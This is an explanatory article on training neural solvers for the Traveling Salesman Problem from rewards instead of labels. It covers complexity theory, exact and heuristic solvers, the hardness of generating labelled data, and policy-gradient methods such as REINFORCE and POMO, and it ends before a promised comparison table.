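# Training on rewards when correct answers are too hard to compute but solutions are cheap to check

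## Finding a short tour and checking one

The usual way to train a machine-learning model is to show it problems with correct answers and adjust it until it reproduces them. For some problems, nobody can supply enough correct answers, but a computer can quickly score any proposed answer, so researchers have trained models on those scores instead. The standard example is the Traveling Salesman Problem (TSP), which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list exactly once and returns to the start, given the distance between each pair of cities. Mathematicians have studied it since about 1930. It comes up whenever something has to visit many points, such as a delivery van or a drill making holes in a circuit board.

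An *instance* of the problem is a particular set of cities and the distances between them. A proposed tour is *feasible* if it visits every city exactly once and returns to the start, and *optimal* if no feasible tour is shorter. A computer can test feasibility by ticking off each city, and find the tour's length by adding up the distances along the way. Both take a single pass over the tour, so twenty cities need twenty ticks and twenty additions. The TSP is easy to check in this sense. Optimality is harder to check because it is a claim about every other feasible tour, and no one knows a quick method that works on every instance.

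Four cities are enough to show the difference. Let the distances be AB = 2, BC = 3, CD = 4, DA = 5, AC = 5 and BD = 7. Only three tours exist:

| Tour | Distances | Length | Longer than the best by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C–D–A | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 | 14 | 0% |
| A–B–D–C–A | 2 + 7 + 4 + 5 | 18 | 29% |
| A–C–B–D–A | 5 + 3 + 7 + 5 | 20 | 43% |

The last column is the *optimality gap*, the usual measure of how good a tour is. A checker has to confirm that a route is feasible before comparing its length. The round trip A–B–C–B–A has length 10, less than any tour in the table, but only because it leaves out D.

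With four cities, we can find the shortest tour by listing them all, but the number of tours grows very fast. Since a tour is a loop, it can start anywhere, so we can fix the first city and put the other n − 1 cities in any of (n − 1)! orders. This counts each loop twice, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different tours. For n = 4 that is 3. For n = 20 it is about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer that measured a billion tours a second would need nearly two years to check them all. For n = 25 it would need almost ten million years.

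Better methods avoid most of this work. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, noticed that if two partial routes have visited the same cities and end in the same city, only the shorter one matters. Their method stores the shortest partial route for each combination of visited cities and current city, and it needs on the order of n²2ⁿ steps. That is about 420 million steps for 20 cities, which a laptop can easily handle, but more than 10³⁴ for 100 cities. In the sixty years since, nobody has got the base of the exponential below 2 for arbitrary distances. *Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lowers it to about 1.957, but only for networks in which the cities fall into two groups and every road runs between the groups.

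### Why a yes is easier to prove than a no

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, deals mostly with yes/no questions. The TSP becomes one when we ask whether there is a tour of length at most L. This change loses little, because if the distances are whole numbers, someone who could answer the yes/no question quickly could also find the optimal length quickly, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

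The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. This is usually what "fast" means in this field. The class NP contains the yes/no problems in which every yes has a short proof that a computer can check fast. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial".) The TSP with a target belongs to NP because a tour that meets the target proves a yes. For the four cities and L = 15, the tour A–B–C–D–A has length 14, so the answer is yes. Anyone can check this by adding the four distances, regardless of how the tour was found.

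A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP. To show that the TSP is NP-hard, it is enough to show that another NP-hard problem can be quickly converted into it. In 1972 Karp proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a road network contains a loop that passes through every town once. To convert a network of n towns into a TSP, we set the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and 2 otherwise. A tour of length n then exists exactly when the network has such a loop. A fast algorithm for the TSP would therefore yield one for Karp's problem, and so for every problem in NP.

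For the same four cities and L = 13, the answer is no, and no single tour can prove it. Because the distances are whole numbers, this answer also means that the tour of length 14 is optimal. The class coNP consists of the problems in which every *no* has a short, quickly checkable proof, and nobody knows whether the TSP with a target belongs to it.

Individual instances can still have a short proof that the answer is no, as the four cities do. Every tour uses two roads at each city. The two shortest roads at A add up to 7, those at B to 5, those at C to 7 and those at D to 9, for a total of 28. Adding up the roads a tour uses at each city counts every road twice, so no tour can be shorter than half of 28, which is 14. On most instances the same argument gives a number below the length of the best tour, and it can't settle the question for lengths between the two. If every no answer for the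 TSP had a short proof, every problem in NP would have short proofs for its no answers too, because the TSP is NP-hard, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists expect that they are not.

### What remains unproved in December 2026

Whether P equals NP is still an open question, though AI models have settled many related problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026. He firmly believes that P and NP differ and does not expect to live to see a proof, by people or machines. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent but would not guess whether a proof was days or years away. The day before that post, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released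 a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for formulas built from additions and multiplications, which researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP.

Whether NP equals coNP is also an open question. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm for any problem in NP would also answer the reversed question, with yes and no swapped, so NP would equal coNP. A proof that NP and coNP differ would therefore prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has done. The claim that nobody has proved NP and coNP equal rests on the absence of any such announcement. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) still listed the related questions about the length of proofs as open on 5 December, but one person maintains that site, and it is weak evidence by itself.

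In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted one familiar assumption about hardness, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with algorithms that their models had found. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3SAT must grow exponentially with the number n of variables. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model found the core of the method without human input. The improvement is slight. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new exponent as n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor, whereas under the hypothesis it would be at least a fixed multiple of n.

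Very little has changed for anyone who wants a short tour. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store such a formula. Even in theory, it is doubtful that the gain carries over to tours. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes an obstacle for problems whose solution must be connected. The natural way to write that requirement as a formula takes on the order of n log n variables, and the extra variables cancel the saving. A tour must also be connected, so the TSP appears to face the same obstacle. Brunner and colleagues rely instead on a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which the new algorithms do not refute. If it holds, no algorithm can find the shortest tour through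 n points in the plane in time 2 to the power n^0.49, for example, which still grows much faster than any fixed power of n.

### Programs that find tours

These statements are all about the hardest instances of a given size. Fortnow points out in the same post that P could differ from NP even if practical programs did well on the problems people care about. In 2006, for example, William Cook and others solved a TSP instance with 85,900 points from the layout of a microchip, and proved that their tour was optimal.

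They used Concorde, the best-known *exact solver* for the TSP, which Cook had developed with David Applegate, Robert Bixby and Vašek Chvátal. Concorde searches for short tours and also computes a lower bound on the length of any tour, like the sum of 28 for the four cities. For the bound, it drops the rule that the roads must form a single loop and finds the shortest selection that gives each city two roads, allowing fractions of a road. The result often contains separate small loops, so Concorde adds a constraint that rules them out and solves the problem again, which gives a higher bound. When further constraints stop helping, it picks a road and treats tours with that road and tours without it as separate cases. Once the bound reaches the length of the best tour found so far, that tour is optimal.

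The record of such a run is a proof of optimality, but it is not guaranteed to be short. In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) built sets of points in the plane that require exponentially many constraints against separate loops. With fewer constraints, some set of disconnected loops is still shorter than the best tour. Concorde's running time on these instances also grows exponentially, even though its lower bound is very close to the length of the best tour.

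A *heuristic solver* runs faster because it doesn't have to prove that its tour is the shortest. The simplest one, nearest neighbour, always goes to the closest unvisited city. Starting from A in the four-city example, it goes to B, C and D and finds the tour of length 14. Starting from B, it goes to A, where C and D are tied at 5 away. If it picks C, it then goes to D and has to return to B along the long road BD, which makes a tour of length 18.

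The 2-opt method repairs mistakes like this. It removes two roads from a tour, reconnects the pieces the other way round and keeps the change if the tour is shorter. In the tour of length 18, replacing BD and AC, which total 12, with BC and DA, which total 8, gives a tour of length 14. 2-opt stops when no such exchange helps, and on larger instances the tour it stops at is often not optimal. The Lin–Kernighan method chains exchanges, so it can replace several roads in one move. Keld Helsgaun's version, LKH, considers only a handful of promising roads at each city and is among the strongest heuristic solvers. For many instances with millions of cities, heuristics find tours within 2 or 3 per cent of the optimum. Confirming that figure requires a lower bound on the optimal length, because a tour's own length doesn't show how close it is to the optimum.

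### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, can replace these hand-written rules. Training sets these values. A typical network for the TSP reads an instance and builds a tour city by city, giving each possible next city a probability. Together, these probabilities determine a probability for every tour, and training shifts probability towards the good ones. Training methods differ in where they get the information about which tours are good.

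One source is a *label*, a correct or nearly correct answer for the model to imitate. For the four cities, the label is A–B–C–D–A, and training makes the model more likely to produce that tour. Someone must first run Concorde or LKH to find each label. A label also doesn't rank the wrong answers, so it doesn't show that the tour of length 18 is better than the tour of length 20.

The other source is a *reward*, a number that training is designed to maximize. The model proposes tours, and a *checker*, a small program that takes an instance and a proposed answer, tests whether each tour is feasible and adds up its length. The reward is the negative of the length, so shorter tours get higher rewards. Suppose the model proposes the tours of length 18 and 20. Their rewards are −18 and −20, and training shifts probability from the longer tour to the shorter one. Neither tour is optimal, but the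 model can improve without anyone having found the tour of length 14.

The reward alone doesn't show whether a tour is optimal. On the four cities, −14 is the best possible reward, but you can't tell that from the number itself. Researchers who train without labels therefore still tend to run Concorde or LKH on a modest set of test instances, because they need a reference tour or a lower bound to measure the optimality gap.

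## Why correct answers cannot be supplied at scale

Training on labels requires many instances with known answers. Researchers can run an exact or heuristic solver on each instance, build instances around answers chosen beforehand, or alter solved instances in ways that keep the answer correct. Solvers become slow or inaccurate as instances grow. Building or altering instances is fast, but it produces only some of the instances a model may be given.

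### Running an exact solver

Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019, *An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem*) trained networks on a million instances each of 20, 50 and 100 cities, using optimal tours from Concorde as labels. They report Concorde's approximate time per instance. Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026, *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*) report its total time for 128 test instances at 500 cities and at 1,000. The last column shows how long it would take to compute a million labels one after another.

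| Cities | Source | Time per instance | Time for a million labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Joshi and colleagues | 1 ms | 17 minutes |
| 50 | Joshi and colleagues | 10 ms | 3 hours |
| 100 | Joshi and colleagues | 250 ms | 3 days |
| 500 | Davidovitch and colleagues | 18 s | 7 months |
| 1,000 | Davidovitch and colleagues | 187 s | 6 years |

The two sources used different machines, so the comparison between 100 and 500 cities is approximate. Because the instances are independent, a hundred processors would finish the six years of computing in about three weeks, but the computation must be repeated for every new size and kind of instance. Joshi and colleagues judged datasets above 1,000 cities impractical on a machine like theirs, and Davidovitch and colleagues call exact solving "out of reach" at 10,000.

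Labelled datasets therefore shrink as instances grow. Davidovitch and colleagues trained on 1.26 million labelled instances with 100 cities, 64,000 with 1,000 and none with 10,000. Many researchers label only small instances and hope that the model works on larger ones. *Connected by Construction* (2026), for example, trains on Concorde's tours of 100 cities and applies the model to other sizes without further training. *GELD* (2025) uses labels for small instances and the model's own improved tours for larger ones, where correct labels take too much computation. Exact answers can be unavailable even for testing. *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (2026) omits them for larger instances where the solver doesn't finish in time.

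More computers raise the limit. *FloydNet* (2026) reports using over a million core-hours of Concorde runs, more than a century on one processor core, to solve 40 million instances of 10 to 200 cities. That is at least 90 seconds per instance, far more than the quarter of a second in the table. Part of the difference may be because some instances had random whole-number distances instead of points in a plane, and the hardest ones needed repeated runs with different settings.

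### Several optimal tours, one label

An instance can have more than one optimal tour, but a label contains only one of them. In the four-city example, if the road BD had length 3 instead of 7, the tour A–B–D–C–A would have length 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14, the same as A–B–C–D–A. Training on the label A–B–C–D–A would make the other tour less likely, although it is just as good. A reward based on length would give both tours −14.

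Ties cause particular trouble for networks that predict a separate probability for each road. Suppose the training data contain many instances like this one, and each tour is the label for half of them. The roads AB and CD belong to both tours, so they get a probability near 1. The other four roads get about one half each, and these probabilities don't show which of those roads belong to the same tour.

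*FloydNet* deals with ties by training a model that can produce different tours for the same instance. To make a second dataset with fewer ties, the researchers changed the distances slightly, solved each instance again and kept it only if Concorde returned the same tour. This removed about 90 per cent of the instances. The stage, which included running a heuristic solver for comparison, took over a million further core-hours and left 4 million instances, so each one required at least half a core-hour in all. The procedure doesn't prove that each remaining instance has only one optimal tour.

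Agreement with a label is also a poor measure of a tour because a few wrong roads can make the tour longer or break it into separate loops while barely changing the score. Researchers often report the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted roads that are in the label with the share of the label's roads that the model predicted. Across the models in *FloydNet*, F1 stayed above 90 per cent, while the share of instances on which the model found an optimal tour ranged from 0 to 96 per cent.

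### Labels from heuristic solvers

Heuristic solvers are much faster than exact ones. Davidovitch and colleagues ran LKH-3, a later version of LKH, on the same 128 instances of 1,000 cities. It took 56 seconds in total, compared with 6.65 hours for Concorde, and its tours were on average 0.036 per cent longer than the optimum. The labels in their TSP training sets also come from LKH-3.

A model that imitates such tours also learns the solver's mistakes, because the labels don't show which roads are wrong. At 0.036 per cent this hardly matters, but other heuristics and other problems give worse labels. Linkern, a program based on the Lin–Kernighan method, found an optimal tour for only 38.8 per cent of the random-distance instances in *FloydNet* with between 100 and 200 cities, and for 16.1 per cent of those with at least 180. Its tours were only about 0.3 per cent too long, so they would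 still be useful labels for training a model to find short tours, but most would be wrong if the goal were the shortest tour. The network trained on Concorde's labels found an optimal tour for 99.8 per cent of the same instances when it had ten attempts at each.

Delivery problems with several vans are harder for heuristics. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, vans with limited capacity start from one depot. HGS is a leading heuristic solver for it. Davidovitch and colleagues compared short and long HGS runs on 128 instances with 500 customers each. The short runs took 52 seconds in total, but their routes were 2.96 per cent longer than those from runs totalling 55 hours. For 10,000 customers, they ran HGS for four hours on each test instance. Labelling their 20,000 training instances in the same way would take about nine years on one core. Those labels wouldn't be optimal either,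 since a model they trained on route length found routes about 0.1 per cent shorter than the four-hour runs did.

### Starting from the answer

Making up a problem with a known answer is often easier than solving a given problem. To build a TSP instance with a known optimal tour, we can choose any tour of n cities, then give its roads length 1 and all other roads length 2. The chosen tour has length n, and no tour can be shorter, because every tour has n roads of length at least 1. This takes almost no time even for thousands of cities.

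A model can solve these instances by following the roads of length 1, which won't help it on other instances. We can hide the tour better by giving some other roads length 1 too. The chosen tour stays optimal, but the instances are still special, because all distances are 1 or 2 and the best tour uses only the short roads.

Lample and Charton used a similar idea to train a network on symbolic integration, where the task is to find a function with a given derivative. They could differentiate a function, which is easy, and use the derivative as the problem and the function as its label. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) cites Ernest Davis's criticism that problems made by such methods lack variety and that the relative size of the two functions can reveal information about the answer. Researchers also build problems around known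 answers to train language models.

Altering solved instances is just as quick. If we add 3 to the length of every road at city A, every tour gets longer by 6, because every tour uses exactly two of those roads. The shortest tour therefore stays the shortest, and the old label is still correct. We can repeat this with other cities and amounts to turn one solved instance into thousands. But these are all versions of the same instance, so training data made this way covers little of the variety among instances.

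### Why a fast generator cannot cover an NP-hard problem

Yehuda and colleagues proved that no fast method can avoid these faults entirely if NP and coNP are different classes.

A *sampler* is a program that uses random bits to produce an instance of a chosen size together with its correct yes/no label. It is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, and *complete* if it can produce every instance beyond some size. The theorem is that no NP-hard problem has a sampler that is both efficient and complete, unless NP = coNP.

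The sampler's coin flips serve as the proof. Suppose an efficient sampler outputs an instance with the label "no", and someone records the flips it used. Anyone can rerun the sampler with those flips, and it will output the same instance with the same label. Since a sampler's labels are always correct, this proves that the answer is no. The proof is short because a program can't flip more coins than it takes steps, and checking it takes only one run of a fast program. The flips prove a "yes" in the same way.

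Every yes or no answer on the instances that the sampler can produce therefore has a short proof, so the problem restricted to these instances lies in both NP and coNP. If the sampler were complete, these would be all the instances. Every no answer for the TSP with a target length would then have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP.

The same argument shows that the restricted problem is easier than the original. Suppose we could quickly convert every instance of some NP-hard problem into an instance that the sampler can produce, with the same answer. Whenever that answer is no, the coin flips that produce the converted instance would be a short proof of it, so NP would again equal coNP. If NP and coNP differ, no such conversion exists, and the restricted problem is not NP-hard in this sense.

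The theorem applies both to instances built around an answer and to instances made by altering solved ones. It still applies if a slow solver labelled the original instances, because a fixed collection of solved instances can be written into the sampler.

The sampled problem may be easier than the original and still be hard, because the model receives only the instance and not the flips. Yehuda and colleagues describe a worst case in which the sampled problem is trivial. They start with a set of bit strings that fast programs almost never produce. Each instance is a string, inside or outside the set, with an extra bit in front. If the extra bit is 1, the answer is yes when the string is outside the set. If it is 0, the answer is yes when the string is inside. A sampler almost always produces strings outside the set, so the extra bit nearly always gives the answer. This example is less secure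 than the theorem because it requires that deciding membership of the set be NP-hard, and the printed proof contains no argument for that.

### The experiment with database queries

Yehuda and colleagues also tested what happens to a model trained on altered instances. Their problem was to decide whether one database query contains another. Query q *contains* query p if, in every database, every result of p is also a result of q. For example, "employees who manage somebody" contains "employees who manage themselves". Deciding containment is NP-hard even for simple queries that consist of a list of conditions.

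They first drew pairs of queries from a distribution in which about half the answers were yes, and labelled them with Vampire, a theorem prover that can take exponential time. They then made 99 more pairs from each one with changes that preserve the label. For example, if q contains p, it still contains p after another condition is added to p, because the extra condition can only remove results. Five networks each trained on 15 million pairs. The networks' average accuracy was 94.2 per cent on 500,000 new pairs, made the same way from freshly labelled ones.

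The researchers then tried two unaltered test sets that they had labelled with a solver. One contained all 537,477,120 pairs in which both queries have two conditions. The other contained 250,000 larger pairs, with ten conditions in p and eight in q, split about evenly between yes and no answers. Accuracy was lower on the small pairs than on the original test set, and lower still on the larger ones, but the paper shows these results only in a bar chart, without exact figures. A high score on the small pairs would be weak evidence of skill anyway, because a program that always answers "no" gets more than 90 per cent right.

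A test set from the same generator as the training data can make a model look better than it is. The experiment is weaker evidence about the cause, because the larger pairs were at the top of the size range in training, and networks often do worse on large instances wherever the labels come from. A network trained only on pairs labelled by Vampire would have helped separate the two effects, but the researchers didn't include one. They tried other kinds of network and saw no meaningful difference.

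### Matching the instances that matter

A generator that can't cover every instance might still produce instances like those people want to use the model on. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (Gal, Ascher and Haber, 2026) applies this idea to satisfiability, mostly with 3SAT formulas. Its method guarantees correct labels without running a solver.

To make a satisfiable formula, the researchers choose a true or false value for each variable at random and then write clauses that are true under those values. They match the clauses to a *target*, an existing set of test formulas, on statistics such as clause length, how often each variable appears and how many terms in a clause are true. To make an unsatisfiable formula, they take three variables and include all eight clauses that combine them with and without "not". Whatever values the variables have, one of the eight clauses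 is false, so the formula has no solution. They then add other clauses that match the target.

For large formulas, the method is much faster than the usual approach of drawing random formulas and running a solver on them. Getting one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula with 250 variables took about 4.1 seconds with the solver CaDiCaL and 9 milliseconds with the new method. At 100 variables, the new method was only 2.5 times faster. Gal and colleagues estimate that the solver would need more than a day for 500 variables, but they extrapolated this from smaller formulas.

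The labels were of limited use for training. After training on 10,000 generated formulas, a network correctly classified 64.0 per cent of the easiest test formulas. Half of these were satisfiable, so guessing would get 50 per cent. A solver can label formulas of this size, with 10 to 40 variables, in a few milliseconds. Matching the statistics of the training formulas to the target did help, since a network trained on correctly labelled formulas with unmatched statistics performed close to guessing level.

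The block of eight clauses may be part of the reason. A short program could classify the generated formulas perfectly by looking for three variables that appear in all eight combinations. In the theorem's terms, the block is a short proof of the label that is easy to find. Random test formulas almost never contain such a block, so a network that had learned to look for it would do no better on them than guessing. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that models may overfit to regularities of the generator, and that matching a few statistics doesn't reproduce the structure of industrial formulas.

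Generated formulas were somewhat more useful as a supplement. The network also proposes a value for each variable. When it was trained only on the target's own training set, these values satisfied 94.3 per cent of the clauses in the easy satisfiable formulas. Adding 40,000 generated formulas raised this to 95.1 per cent. Random values would satisfy 87.5 per cent of three-term clauses on average.

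### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about yes/no labels, but the argument also works for optimal tours. Labeling a tour as optimal means claiming that no shorter tour exists, and the sampler's coin flips would prove that claim. Therefore, unless NP = coNP, no efficient sampler can supply a guaranteed optimal tour for every instance. The argument doesn't apply to tours that are merely good, such as those found by a heuristic, because labeling them doesn't rule out shorter tours. Yehuda and colleagues leave open whether networks can learn to find approximate answers.

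The theorem also does not rule out labels at any particular size. It concerns how running time grows, and it does not cover exact solvers because they are not efficient in its sense. Concorde, for example, can label any 100-city instance in a fraction of a second. Such labels can be very effective for training. The network in *FloydNet* trained only on instances of up to 100 cities, but its 99.8 per cent was for instances of up to 200.

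The theorem also leaves open how many instances a sampler must miss, and whether anyone would want to solve them. A model can fail on some instances and still be useful for ordinary ones. Yehuda and colleagues give the example of elastic image matching, or stretching one image to fit another. Finding the best match is NP-hard, but machine learning does very well in computer vision.

Finally, the theorem applies only to generators that provide labels. Yehuda and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, does not need labels. A program can place 10,000 cities at random almost instantly, and Davidovitch and colleagues trained on 6,400 instances of that size without labels.

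## Using the length of a tour as the reward

Without labels, a network has to learn from the lengths of tours that it builds itself.

### Building a feasible tour

In the most common design, the network adds one city to the tour at a time. It first uses the coordinates of all the cities to compute a list of numbers describing each city and its surroundings. At every step, it uses these lists, the starting city and the current city to give each city a score, or *logit*. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to 1 and a higher score means a higher probability.

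Nothing so far prevents a second visit to the same city. The program therefore sets the score of every visited city to minus infinity before applying the softmax, which gives those cities probability 0. Researchers call this *masking*.

Suppose an untrained network starts at A in the four-city example and gives all cities equal scores. With A masked, B, C and D have probability 1/3 each. If the program draws B, it masks B too, and C and D have probability 1/2 each. If it then draws C, only D is left, and after D the program returns to A. The order A–B–C–D therefore has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6. The same loop in the opposite direction also has probability 1/6, so this tour, which has length 14, has probability 1/3. The tours of length 18 and 20 also have probability 1/3 each.

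The network's *policy* is the set of probabilities it gives to all tours of an instance. During training, the program samples from the policy, choosing each city at random according to its probability, so that it tries different tours. After training, users can take the most probable city at every step, which gives a single *greedy* tour, or sample many tours and keep the shortest.

Masking is important because a reward based on length alone favours routes that skip cities, such as the round trip A–B–C–B–A. Networks trained on labels also produce invalid tours. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, trained a network to copy a solver's tours. With more than 20 cities, the network found no valid tour for at least 10 per cent of instances unless they restricted its search to valid ones.

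In the TSP, masking visited cities is enough to ensure a feasible tour, because any route that has not repeated a city can still be completed. But if each city is open only at certain hours, a first choice that looks harmless may make it impossible to reach another city in time. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016) point out that finding the safe choices can take nearly as much searching as finding the best tour. They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for each broken rule and discarding infeasible answers afterwards, but they did not test this.

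### From lengths to a gradient

Write p(t) for the probability of tour t and R(t) for its reward, which is minus its length. Training tries to maximize the average reward J, the sum of p(t)R(t) over all tours. It does so by following the *gradient* ∇J, which records how fast J changes with each of the network's adjustable values. Adjusting the network changes the probabilities of the tours and leaves their lengths alone, so

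∇J = Σ R(t) ∇p(t) = Σ p(t) R(t) ∇log p(t).

The second step uses ∇log p(t) = ∇p(t)/p(t). The result is an average over tours, weighted by how often the policy produces them, so a program can estimate it from a few sampled tours without listing all (n − 1)!/2. For each sample, the program computes the adjustments to the policy that would make that tour more likely and multiplies them by the reward. Ronald Williams published this rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, the simplest *policy gradient* method.

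The probability of a tour is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so log p(t) is the sum of their logs, and every choice in the tour gets the same multiplier. A good choice in a bad tour therefore becomes less likely, along with the tour's other choices. Only over many samples does a good choice become more likely overall, because it appears in short tours more often than in long ones.

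There is a further source of noise. All the rewards are negative, so the rule as it stands makes every sampled tour less likely, and long tours only more strongly so. Subtracting a comparison value b, the *baseline*, from every reward fixes this:

∇J = Σ p(t) (R(t) − b) ∇log p(t).

The baseline b doesn't change the average gradient. The extra term is b times Σ p(t)∇log p(t). That sum equals Σ ∇p(t), which is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline may differ between instances, but it must not depend on the sampled tour.

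Suppose each of the three tours of the four cities has its own logit and a probability of 1/3. The mean length is (14 + 18 + 20)/3 = 17.33. When the program samples a tour, ∇log p(t) is 2/3 for that tour's logit and −1/3 for each of the others. The table shows what each possible sample contributes to the logit of the shortest tour.

| Sampled tour | No baseline | Baseline of −17.33 |
|---|---|---|
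| Length 14 | −9.33 | +2.22 |
| Length 18 | +6.00 | +0.22 |
| Length 20 | +6.67 | +0.89 |
| Average | +1.11 | +1.11 |

Without a baseline, sampling the shortest tour lowers that tour's logit, and only sampling other tours raises it. Adding the baseline leaves the average at 1.11 but reduces the standard deviation from 7.4 to 0.8.

The gradients on the logits of the three tours are +1.11, −0.22 and −0.89. Each is the mean length minus the tour's length, multiplied by the tour's probability. For the shortest tour, that is 3.33 × 1/3. Adding a tenth of these gradients to the logits raises the probability of the shortest tour from 33.3 to 37.1 per cent and cuts the mean length from 17.33 to 17.12. The calculation uses only the three lengths, not the fact that 14 is optimal, so the gradients would be the same if the instance had a shorter tour that the policy never produced.

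### From the pointer network to many starting cities

Vinyals and colleagues built a network that reads the cities in sequence and at each step "points" to one of them, so it can handle instances of different sizes. They trained it on a million labelled examples. For up to 20 cities, they computed optimal tours with the Held–Karp method. For 50 cities this took too much computation, so they used heuristics, and the network's results depended on which heuristic they chose. A weak heuristic produced tours with an average length of 6.46, and the network trained on them averaged 6.42. A better heuristic averaged 5.79, and the network trained on its tours averaged 6.09.

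Bello and colleagues trained a similar network with minus the tour length as the reward, using new random instances in every batch. Their baseline came from a second network, the *critic*, which learned to predict the length of the policy's tours on each instance. Some sets of cities need longer tours than others, so with a simpler baseline, such as a running average over all instances, even an optimal tour could look worse than average and become less likely. The table gives average tour lengths for random points in a square of side 1. The label-trained results for 20 and 50 cities come from Vinyals and colleagues.

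| Training and use | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 3.88 | 6.09 | 10.81 |
| Trained on length, greedy tour | 3.89 | 5.95 | 8.30 |
| Trained on length, best of 1.28 million samples | 3.82 | 5.70 | 7.88 |
| Optimal | 3.82 | 5.68 | 7.77 |

Bello and colleagues concluded that rewards work significantly better than labels, but the table supports this only in part. At 20 cities, where the labels were optimal, the two kinds of training performed equally well. At 50 cities, the labels came from a heuristic. The 100-city figure is from the researchers' own label-trained network, which was trained on a million optimal tours, and they acknowledge that their label-trained networks did worse than those of Vinyals and colleagues. Sampling was also slow. Drawing 1.28 million tours for one 100-city instance took 44 minutes, while Concorde found the optimal tour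 and proved it optimal in 0.22 seconds.

Because the reward requires no label, a network can also be trained directly on the instance that someone wants to solve. Bello and colleagues tried this, starting with an untrained network. After 25 hours on a single 100-city instance, it had typically found a tour about 5 per cent longer than the optimum.

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (*Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, 2018) replaced the pointer network with a network based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The new network relates every city to every other one, and the order in which the cities are listed doesn't affect its output. They also replaced the critic with a *rollout baseline*. A frozen copy of the network builds a greedy tour for each instance, and the sampled tour counts as good if it is shorter than the greedy one. After each round of training,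 the current network replaces the copy if it does significantly better on 10,000 separate instances. At 100 cities, greedy tours were 4.5 per cent longer than the optimum, compared with 6.9 per cent for Bello and colleagues' network. The best of 1,280 sampled tours was 2.3 per cent longer than the optimum.

At 100 cities, training on tour length avoided the need for labels but did not give shorter tours than training on labels. It used 128 million random instances and took about two days on two graphics processors. Labelling that many instances with Concorde would take about a year of computing, at the quarter of a second each that Joshi and colleagues measured. But a network trained on labels can use far fewer instances, and Joshi and colleagues used a million. In a later comparison, their network, with a search over many candidate tours, produced tours 1.39 per cent longer than optimal,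 while the best of Kool and colleagues' samples were 1.98 per cent longer.

That comparison comes from *POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020), which improved the training again. A tour is a loop, so it has no best starting city, but earlier networks picked one, and the choice influenced the rest of the tour. POMO starts one tour from every city, so a 100-city instance gives 100 tours, and the mean of their rewards is the baseline for each.

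This mean includes the sampled tour itself, which breaks the condition on baselines, but this only multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 1/n, a reduction of 1 per cent for 100 tours, and doesn't change its direction. In return, about half of the tours usually count as good, whereas with a rollout baseline most count as bad because a randomly sampled tour rarely beats a greedy one.

POMO's training reduced the gap at 100 cities from 3.51 to 1.07 per cent, with the same kind of network and one greedy tour per instance. Part of the gain may come from training on more tours, since each instance supplied 100, although an epoch took only seven minutes instead of six. After training, taking the best of the greedy tours from all 100 starting cities reduced the gap to 0.46 per cent. Repeating this on eight flipped and rotated copies of the map reduced it to 0.14 per cent and took about a minute for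 10,000 instances.

Researchers still use REINFORCE with POMO's baseline. *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026), for example, applies it to routes where a vehicle must collect each parcel before delivering it. *RL4CO* (Berto, Hua and colleagues, 2025) provides a software library for training on rewards in 27 problems, including scheduling and chip design. For a new problem, a researcher has to supply the mask and the reward, which is usually much less work than designing a solver.

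### Comparison with LKH

By 2026, learned solvers had come very close to LKH on small random instances, but they fell behind on larger ones and especially on instances unlike their training data. In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran many of them on random points and on standard benchmark instances, including circuit layouts and the towns of real countries. Two solvers in the table, ICAM and L2R, learned from tour length. DRHG, the most accurate learned solver on the benchmarks overall, repeatedly removes and rebuilds parts of a tour. Random insertion is a simple heuristic that takes the cities in random order and puts each one where it lengthens the tour least.

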